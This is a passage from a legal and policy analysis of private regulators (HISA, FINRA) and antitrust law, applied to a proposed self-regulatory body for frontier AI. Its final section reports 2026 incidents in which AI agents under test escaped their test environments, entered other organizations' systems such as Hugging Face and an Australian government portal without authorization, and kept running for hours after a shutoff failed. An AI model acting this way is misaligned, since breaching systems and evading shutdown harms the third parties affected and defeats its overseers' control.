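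HISA told the Supreme Court in 2024 that track conditions were improving and fewer horses were dying, according to SCOTUSblog. HISA made this assessment of its own work while asking the Court for relief. The courts were not deciding whether the program works.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | Struck down HISA's rulemaking |
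| December 2022 | Congress | Let the FTC change HISA's rules |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan, Tennessee) | Upheld the amended Act |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Accepted the rulemaking, struck down the enforcement |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit (Arkansas, Iowa and five other states) | Upheld both |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider |
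| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld both again |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down the enforcement again |

In 2022, the FTC had to approve any HISA rule that was consistent with the Act, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to HISA's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's view. The Fifth Circuit held that this put the private body above the agency. Within weeks, Congress amended the Act, borrowing from the Maloney Act, so that the FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, much as the SEC can change FINRA's.

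All three appeals courts have accepted the fix. The challengers argued that a bad rule could still bind people until the FTC changed it, and the judges replied that the FTC could delay a rule's effective date. A statute for an AI body could therefore copy the Maloney Act's wording and be fairly safe constitutionally, at least for writing rules. NERC's position is less clear, because FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards and none of these cases tested that arrangement.

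### Whether review afterwards is enough

Writing rules is a legislative power, while investigating, searching, fining and suing are executive powers. In the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Kyle Duncan asked who decides to take each of these enforcement steps against a horse owner. Under the Act, HISA or its contractor decides, without having to ask the FTC.

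His examples come from FTC files. Three private investigators went to one woman's home, questioned her, and searched her barn and her mother's car. HISA fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. In another case, investigators found two buckets of a substance in a veterinarian's trailer two weeks after a ban on it took effect. HISA fined him $5,000 and suspended him for 14 months, although it conceded he had bought it long before the ban and forgotten it was there.

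HISA's best defense was that the FTC can reverse any penalty. The Fifth Circuit rejected this for three reasons. First, the investigators have already searched the barn by the time the FTC sees the case. Second, the penalty takes effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends it. Third, many people settle, as the woman in the first case eventually did, so the FTC never reviews their cases. The court compared HISA to private car enthusiasts whom a city lets stop and ticket speeding drivers, and most people would say those enthusiasts enforce the speed limit even if the mayor hears appeals.

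The Act also lets HISA sue for an injunction in federal court, and it gives the FTC no role in that decision before or after it is made. The Fifth Circuit thought this alone showed that HISA was not subordinate to the FTC.

Oklahoma and its allies challenged the enforcement provisions on their face, so they had to show that no use of them could be constitutional. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit gave a simple example that defeats this claim. In it, a camera films a jockey whipping a horse too much, so HISA needs no search or subpoena. The only dispute is over the size of the penalty, which the FTC can review from scratch before it becomes final. HISA had never used its power to sue, so Sutton left the question of whether that power is constitutional for a case in which HISA uses it.

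Sutton also thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to control enforcement as closely as it liked, for example by requiring HISA to drop a misguided investigation or to get permission before opening one. In September 2025 HISA proposed a rule under which it would need the FTC's approval to issue a subpoena or file a lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit took this as proof that the agency was in charge. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had already divided the work among the FTC, HISA and the contractor, and that an agency cannot change that division by rule. It noted that under the Act's provision on deceptive horse sales, HISA may only recommend that the FTC act, and inferred that Congress knew how to require the agency's consent when it wanted to.

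The Fifth Circuit describes more realistically what happens to a horse owner, because an appeal to the Federal Trade Commission months later is a poor substitute for having a public official make the original decision. But the Sixth Circuit is more convincing on procedure. Courts do not usually strike down every use of a power because some uses are troubling, and a trainer whose barn HISA wrongly searched could still sue over that search.

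Drafters of a new statute can avoid most of this disagreement by writing into the law that the agency must consent to subpoenas and lawsuits. Both courts would presumably accept that, since they disagree over whether the FTC can add the requirement later.

### Both courts cite the telephone case

Between the two rounds of horse racing decisions, the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. Phone companies pay into a fund that supports service in poor and rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate they pay using a private company's financial projections, and the challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax.

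The Court disagreed in June 2025. The FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget. The company had to follow the FCC's rules, made no policy, and was "just doing arithmetic". Anyone unhappy with its actions could ask the FCC to review them afresh, and its numbers had no legal effect until the FCC approved them.

Both appeals courts then said that the Supreme Court's decision in the telephone case confirmed their earlier views. The Sixth Circuit relied on the agency's fresh review, which the FTC also provides. The Fifth Circuit noted that the projections had no effect until they were approved, whereas a search or subpoena affects its target immediately. The Fifth Circuit's reading fits the facts of the telephone case more closely, but the Supreme Court was describing an easy case and did not say that every arrangement with weaker safeguards is unconstitutional.

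HISA is still operating. As of June 2026, the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. Texas, which does not take part in HISA, could not send broadcasts of its races to bettors in other states, while Louisiana could because of a court order against HISA.

By the fall of 2026, the Supreme Court had not announced whether it would settle the conflict. Oklahoma filed its request for review in May, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company that lost on one part of the Fifth Circuit's decision, filed its own later. In September, Supreme Court Report, a website that estimates the odds of such requests, gave Gulf Coast's a 28 percent chance of success, compared with about 4 percent for the average paid case. The justices have a strong reason to step in, because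 two appeals courts have considered the same federal law twice and disagreed.

### What this means for FINRA

Courts have upheld FINRA's arrangement for decades, and the Sixth Circuit treats those rulings as support for private regulators that an agency oversees. The Fifth Circuit reads them more narrowly, saying they dealt with the SEC's control over FINRA's rules and never with a claim that FINRA's enforcement was an unlawful delegation of executive power.

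The court also distinguished FINRA from HISA. The SEC can discipline or deregister FINRA, investigate and sue brokers directly, and enforce FINRA's rules itself. The FTC has no such powers under the horse racing law, and only HISA's own board can remove its directors. The court expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, so a drafter who copies the SEC's powers would have a stronger argument in the Fifth Circuit but no guarantee of winning.

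In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an early ruling by the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through an expedited process before the SEC could review the expulsion. A firm that has shut down gains nothing from winning its appeal, so the SEC's later review would have been an "academic exercise". The court left the rest of FINRA's enforcement in place. The Fourth Circuit rejected a broader attack on FINRA in *Black v. SEC* (2025), relying on the SEC's power to review FINRA's decisions.

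Alpine challenged a particular use of FINRA's power, which is the approach the Sixth Circuit recommends. The two decisions are reasonably consistent. Agency review after the fact may be enough for a fine, which the agency can refund, but not for a penalty that puts the firm out of business before the review.

### Officers and the president

Gulf Coast Racing makes a separate argument that would reach much further. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior officers. HISA's directors got their seats through a private nominating committee. If they are officers, their appointments were unlawful, and the FTC's supervision wouldn't fix that.

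The Fifth Circuit held that HISA's directors are not officers because HISA is not part of the government. It used a test from *Lebron*, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as a government body although the law called it private. Amtrak was governmental because Congress had created it by special law, to serve government goals, and had kept the power to appoint most of its directors. HISA failed all three parts. Its founders set it up under Delaware law to deal with their own industry's problems, and the government appoints none of its directors.

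The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the test uses the wrong criterion. In Cato's view, people are officers if they hold significant and continuing federal power, and HISA's directors do because they can issue rules that bind a whole industry. Otherwise, Cato argues, Congress could avoid constitutional limits by handing its powers to corporations.

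The Fifth Circuit answers that the nondelegation doctrine prevents this, because a private body with unsupervised power would be unlawful anyway. That protection depends on how strictly courts enforce the doctrine. It is fairly strong in the Fifth Circuit, where an agency has to control each serious step. In the Sixth Circuit, an agency may satisfy the doctrine with powers it never uses, so a private board could end up exercising a good deal of federal power with neither safeguard.

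Protecting a private regulator from one of the two theories can also expose it to the other. The national horsemen's association told the court that Gulf Coast's claim was "fundamentally incompatible" with its own, since a body is either private or governmental. If the government appoints a body's board in order to control it, the body becomes more like Amtrak, and then the Appointments Clause applies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, offers one solution. The law calls it a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members, and courts treat it as part of the government.

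A supervising agency's independence is also in doubt. Members of the FTC and the SEC serve fixed terms, and since 1935 a Supreme Court precedent had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without good cause. President Trump fired a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025, and in the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, his administration asked the justices to abandon that precedent. They let the dismissal stand while they considered the case. According to Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court*, the term's decisions on executive power significantly expanded presidential authority. The FTC has five seats by law, but the Sixth Circuit's December 2025 opinion names only two commissioners.

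Letting the president fire FTC commissioners at will makes a private regulator like HISA easier to defend in one way. The doctrine exists so that people who use federal power answer to someone the public elected, and at-will dismissal gives the president more direct control over the agency that oversees HISA. But it also removes a reason for having a commission between the regulator and the president. If the commission has to approve each subpoena and penalty, and the president can fire the commissioners, the White House could influence every case. That may not matter much in horse racing, but an AI body would be making decisions about a handful of companies that lobby the president, compete for federal contracts and sometimes quarrel with him in public.

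### Which powers an AI body could use on its own

The doctrine applies only to government power. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic start a standards body and agree to let it test their models, it can inspect, grade and expel them as freely as INPO does, without raising a constitutional problem. The problem arises when Congress makes membership or compliance compulsory.

| Power | Closest precedent | Does the agency have to approve first? |
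|---|---|---|
| Writing binding safety rules | HISA's rules since the 2022 amendment | Yes, and it has to be able to change them |
| Running a test and reporting the score | The telephone fund's projections | Probably not, until the score has legal consequences |
| Subpoenas and compulsory inspections | HISA's investigations | Yes in the Fifth Circuit, not always in the Sixth |
| Fines | HISA's penalties | Probably yes in the Fifth Circuit, no in the Sixth if review is full |
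| Blocking a release | Alpine's expulsion | Very likely, if the delay does harm that a later win cannot undo |
| Suing a developer | HISA's injunction power | Yes in the Fifth Circuit, undecided in the Sixth |

Testing is the easiest function to delegate to a private body. A laboratory that runs an agreed set of tests and reports that a model helped with 30 percent of the attempted cyberattacks is doing something close to arithmetic. Judging the model too dangerous is a policy decision, which the agency would have to make or adopt. But deciding which tests to run also involves policy. The agency could approve the list of tests as a rule, though it would have to approve new lists often because tests soon go out of date.

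Subpoenas matter in AI because most of the evidence is inside the companies. Brokers promise to give FINRA documents when they join, and HISA's registration works similarly. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether a compulsory promise of this kind waives a person's constitutional objections, whether Congress may require such a waiver as a condition of doing business, or whether the constitutional limits on searches and forced testimony apply to HISA's investigators at all. A developer that refused to hand over its model's parameters would raise all three questions in its first lawsuit.

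For a fine, the simplest fix is to treat the private body's decision as a proposal that takes effect only after the agency has reviewed it or let a deadline pass without acting. The body loses little by waiting, since large AI companies can still pay a few months later. It is less certain that the agency's silence would count as approval. In the telephone case, the court emphasized that the FCC had a chance to review the numbers, which suggests that an opportunity for review may be enough.

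The power to block a release is the one that supporters of a private AI body most want and the hardest to give it. A blocked developer would be in a better position than Alpine because it could keep selling its older models. But if a competitor released a similar model while the appeal was pending, the developer might never recover the customers it lost, and it would argue this in court. It would be legally safer for Congress to prohibit any covered release until the agency approves it, with the private body advising, because the statute and the agency would then be blocking the release. This would slow ordinary releases, and the agency would need someone who can act within hours when a model already on sale turns out to be dangerous.

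Thomas's proposed SRO would enforce its rules first and leave review to a later appeal, the sequence that the Fifth Circuit rejected for HISA. It might survive there if the agency could veto individual investigations as well as rules. A developer based in Texas could bring its case in the Fifth Circuit, so a careful drafter would write to satisfy that stricter court.

Prior approval also weakens the practical case for a private body, because an agency without its own experts on frontier models would have to approve subpoenas and release decisions it could not evaluate. The agency could approve everything and might still satisfy the law, since the Sixth Circuit said that its conclusion did not depend on how actively the FTC used its powers. The constitutional test therefore protects the public from a private body that no agency can overrule, but it offers less protection when an agency has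 that power and does not use it.

Kevin Frazier and Zac Morgan both see the Constitution as an obstacle to a FINRA for AI, but they disagree about how large it is. In the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, Frazier calls the case for delegating substantial authority to private experts serious and says other countries may accept a private evaluator more readily than one run by the US government. But he considers the case incomplete because of audited self-regulation's repeated failures and constitutional barriers, which its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

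Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that the barrier cannot be overcome because FINRA is unconstitutional. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Morgan says that FINRA's staff examine firms, write regulations and enforce federal law although nobody appointed them as the Constitution requires. He also objects that FINRA denies the people it regulates the full protection of the Bill of Rights.

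Morgan's argument fails under the law as it stood in the fall of 2026. It depends on the justices judging a body by what it does instead of by who created and controls it. The Fifth Circuit, though skeptical of private regulators, said it was not free to do that. The argument could still succeed if the Supreme Court takes Gulf Coast's case, and it would then apply to FINRA as well as HISA.

Congress could protect an AI body against that risk by having a department head appoint its directors, much as the SEC appoints the accounting board's. The directors would then be government officers, so the private company that the developers are founding for themselves could not take on the job without replacing its board. Congress could still let the body hire engineers at private salaries and charge its members fees, as it did for the accounting board.

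## Antitrust law and industry safety bodies

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint program on smog. Since 1955 the carmakers had shared their patents on pollution-control equipment free of charge. The government charged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, and in buying outsiders' patents. Time reported one example, a $5 to $10 part that captured fumes leaking from the engine. All cars had it from the 1963 models on, but the department said the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The department also said that executives had called new exhaust controls "technologically impossible" for the 1966 models, and that the companies installed them only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.

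No court decided whether this was true. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The carmakers settled in October 1969 and refused any clause admitting liability, which private plaintiffs could have used against them. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Fifteen states, home to over 30 percent of Americans, then asked the Supreme Court to order the companies to run a faster research program, according to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion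 for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The Court told the states to start in a lower court.

A safety body might want to encourage companies to share patents, but if they all receive and install each improvement at the same time, none gains by being first. European carmakers reached a similar result more recently. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, so each could be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for the agreement. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting it.

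### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so a developer can hold back its own model for as long as it likes. A court can infer an unwritten agreement from companies' behavior, though similar behavior alone is not enough.

Courts have read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and they judge reasonableness in two ways. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se (in themselves). The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and the defendants can't argue that they meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition,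 for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The choice between the two tests often decides the case. The stakes are high because a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the damage and can demand all of it from any one of the conspirators. Suppose a court found that a joint slowdown had made 20 million AI subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year. The damage would be $240 million, which would be tripled to $720 million.

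Companies can't defend an agreement against an antitrust claim simply by arguing that it made the public safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client before the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense, even under the rule of reason, because it assumed that "competition itself is unreasonable". In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Court again declined to excuse a restraint because it served important social goals, and said that requests for such exceptions should go to Congress.

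An agreement among AI developers to slow down together is awkward to defend under antitrust law, because the main argument for it is that competition between them is dangerous. A shared safety test is easier to defend because it gives buyers information and lets developers compete on safety, so its supporters can say that it improves competition.

### Standards bodies in court

A standards body can be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that many states have made law. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices was vice chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about delays, and the chairman then wrote the society's answer, which implied that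 Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. Salesmen from the executive's company showed the answer to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing and its leadership had not known about the scheme. The Court reasoned that a body whose opinions have so much influence has to guard against members who misuse them.

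Following an association's rules may not protect companies from antitrust liability either. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no, at a cost of more than $100,000. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel interests had broken none of the association's rules, but a jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Companies may lobby a government together, even for selfish reasons, without violating antitrust law, but the Court refused to extend that protection to lobbying a private association whose voters had a financial interest in the result.

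In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no notice or hearing and refused to tell him why. The exchange argued that federal law required it to police its members. The Supreme Court agreed that this duty could sometimes excuse a collective refusal to deal under antitrust law, but only as far as was necessary for the securities law to work, and not where the target had no chance to respond.

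State power does not automatically exempt a board from antitrust law either. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practicing dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them or their suppliers to stop, and most of the non-dentists left the market. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board run by competitors is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor from outside the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them, and the mere possibility of supervision is not enough. This test is stricter than the Sixth Circuit's constitutional test in the horse racing case, where the FTC's unused powers helped the regulator survive. An AI board set up by a single state and run by developers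 would face the stricter test.

Federal bodies get more protection when an agency has real control over them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's fixed commissions stand because the SEC had the power to change them and had been reviewing them for years. Courts also generally protect FINRA from private damages suits over its regulatory work. This immunity does not cover its members' business conduct, so the Nasdaq dealers who had kept their spreads wide still had to pay investors. INPO and a voluntary AI body have no supervising agency whose control could justify such immunity.

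### Four agreements AI developers might make

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could exchange technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it, with little antitrust risk. *Mondaq's AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques. But if a report describes what an unreleased model did and how much computing power went into it, rivals can learn when a competing product is coming and how good it will be. The body's staff could collect the reports and remove such details before passing the reports on.

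Adopting a common test is also fairly safe as long as each developer decides for itself what to do about a bad score. Most of the risk lies in how the body writes and interprets the test. Suppose it failed any developer that could not withdraw a model after release. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but no developer of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) could pass, and those developers would compare themselves to the plastic-pipe makers. A 2004 law lets a standards body whose procedures are open, balanced and subject to appeal register its work with the government. Courts then apply the rule of reason to the body and award only actual damages against it. The law does not extend these protections to the companies that take part.

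Refusing to deal with a developer that fails the test is much riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without their trade association's seal of approval, and the Supreme Court held that the maker of a rejected burner could sue without proving wider harm to the market. The closest AI case would be an agreement by cloud companies not to rent computers to a developer that had failed. Google both rents out computers and competes with the developers that rent them. Expelling a company from an association that shares advice is safer, because courts apply the per se rule to expulsion mainly when the association controls something competitors need.

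The penalties that a company can't ignore are also the ones most likely to violate antitrust law when a voluntary safety body imposes them. A government can legally impose them instead, as can an insurer or customer acting on its own judgment.

Jointly delaying training or release is the riskiest of the four, because the delay is the purpose of the agreement and a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects courts to view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

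Some joint delays are easier to defend than others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested both limits on computing power and checkpoints, which would require a model with a given dangerous ability to meet certain safety conditions before its developer continued. A cap on computing power stops every company regardless of its safety work, whereas a checkpoint lets a company move ahead once it meets the conditions, so companies still compete on capability and safety. The checkpoint therefore looks more like a product standard, although it is still an agreement not to release something customers may want.

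On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies on the other companies' public replies to Amodei that day and on a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

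The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak. Publicly praising an essay does not commit a company to do what it proposes, and Amodei's essay asked for government help with coordination, which suggests that the companies had not yet arranged to coordinate. The July statement asked governments to act, and antitrust law protects that kind of request. If the companies did sign a joint schedule, later plaintiffs would have proof of an agreement.

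### Safety rules as protection for incumbents

Even a sincere agreement to slow down could profit AI developers the way a cartel would. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $5 billion more on their next model, mainly to keep up with the others. If only one skips this spending, it loses customers. If all four skip it, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers, who get a worse product than they would have had. The companies would therefore have a financial reason to agree whether or not the next model was dangerous.

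The savings wouldn't last if a fifth company kept going, so the four would also need rules that bind or hinder the others. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, made roughly this point on September 15, when he said "all of my alarm bells go off" if companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He said they were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

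Compliance costs can protect large companies from competition even if no one intends it. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $500 million. Exempting companies below a threshold delays the problem until a successful one grows past it. Thomas recognizes that incumbents would want to set the threshold to suit themselves, and would leave the decision to the supervising agency. He would still make startups that develop frontier models members so that they could vote on the rules, and he thinks compliance would cost little compared with training such a model. That is a good argument for a company already training at that scale, but a weaker one for a company deciding whether to try.

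The case for the developers is that legal uncertainty prevents useful work. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue, as well as the Justice Department, and triple damages make caution sensible. The September lawsuit supports this concern. There is less evidence that antitrust law is blocking ordinary safety cooperation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to talk about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said there was no need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The concern is therefore much better founded for joint pauses than for sharing information.

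### Exemption, guidance or a government-sponsored agreement

Officials have mostly said that existing law allows enough room for work on safety. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official and head of its antitrust work, said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. He said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same years, also opposed special treatment for AI.

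AI companies kept seeking a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and by October 7 they had approached both Congress and federal regulators, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

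Only Congress can create a real exemption, and it has written a narrow one in a related field. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, but it does not permit price-fixing. A similar law for AI incidents would be easy to draft, but sharing that information is probably legal already. An exemption for joint pauses would change much more, and Congress would have to specify who decides when a pause starts, how long it lasts and whether an agency can end it. Without those limits, the companies that save money by pausing would make the decision themselves.

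Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not attach names to the answers. One respondent warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected even to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition. If that reading is right, agencies can use guidance to explain which agreements don't harm competition, but not to make a harmful agreement lawful on safety grounds.

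Guidance can be general or address a single proposal. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. An AI body could submit its rules for sharing incidents or running tests before using them. A favorable letter would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, though a court might find it persuasive. The letter could also lose value as officials change. Omeed Assefi, the department's acting antitrust chief in April 2026, told Semafor in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that his team discussed collaboration between AI companies every day. By September, Woodward was in charge and the president had nominated Adam Candeub for the permanent job, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

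Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, until Congress acts. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under it. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Unlike a private pact, such an agreement comes with safeguards: officials have to attend the companies' meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose.

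Such an agreement could cover a joint pause as well as shared tests, which makes it the strongest protection available without a new law. It would bind only the companies that signed, and they could leave. The president would also have to find that a threat to national defense justified it. In September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX".

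## What frontier AI firms have done together so far

The leading AI companies already had a joint body when they began asking for an antitrust exemption in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. By June 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

### The Frontier Model Forum

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a proven commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms others on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of dangerous abilities. This standard rises as models improve, unlike a fixed threshold of computing power, but it leaves more room to argue about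 who qualifies. All six members in 2025 were American, and xAI was not among them.

The Forum focuses on the risk that models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. It publishes technical reports, policy briefs and comments on government proposals, and runs a fund for safety research.

In March 2025, 20 months after the Frontier Model Forum was founded, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement is the closest thing in AI to INPO's event-reporting network, but its categories mainly cover what a model can do and how people might attack or misuse it. They do not clearly cover a developer's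 own mistakes, such as leaving a test system connected to the internet, and several of the incidents in 2026 involved such mistakes.

The Forum has also drafted a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and asked for comments by December 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale does not rate how quickly or honestly a company fixes the flaws in its models.

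The Forum does not inspect, grade or fine its members. A company it removed would lose the shared warnings and the working groups but could go on selling its models, as xAI does even though it was not on the 2025 membership list. The Forum asks even less of its members than Responsible Care did in its first decade, because its technical reports are advice, not a code that members promise to follow.

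### The incidents of 2026 and shared fate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Mascellino reports that by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) also lists Google among the companies that confirmed containment failures. It describes a September 20 incident in which an automatic shutoff failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

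These disclosures came close together, which suggests that the first made it harder for other companies to stay silent, or led them to search their own records. Either would be mild peer pressure, though fear of leaks and regulators could have had the same effect. Disclosure was also unreliable. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and the public learned of it on September 23, from the prime minister.

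Australia then provided the clearest evidence so far that AI developers have a shared fate. On November 10 its government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and announced plans for a law covering every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the proposed law would require companies to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly to the government, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The plan has no start date yet and no threshold for which companies it covers. But the law would bind Google and Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the portal, as well as OpenAI.

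The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the industry is weaker evidence. An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). However, Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the companies are not necessarily being investigated because of what one of them did.

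Shared fate is also weaker in AI than it was in nuclear power. In 2026 the US government took no action against AI developers comparable to its halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A business that loses confidence in one developer can switch to another, often within days, so a rival's accident may bring a developer new customers as well as new rules. A utility in 1979 could not gain customers this way because it sold power only in its own territory.

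The two companies with the most disclosures each stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI also canceled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. These decisions were expensive, especially the last, and they are evidence against the view that competitive pressure always overrides safety. But each company was responding to problems with its own models, and there is no public sign that a competitor asked either one to stop.

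### Amodei's essay and the replies

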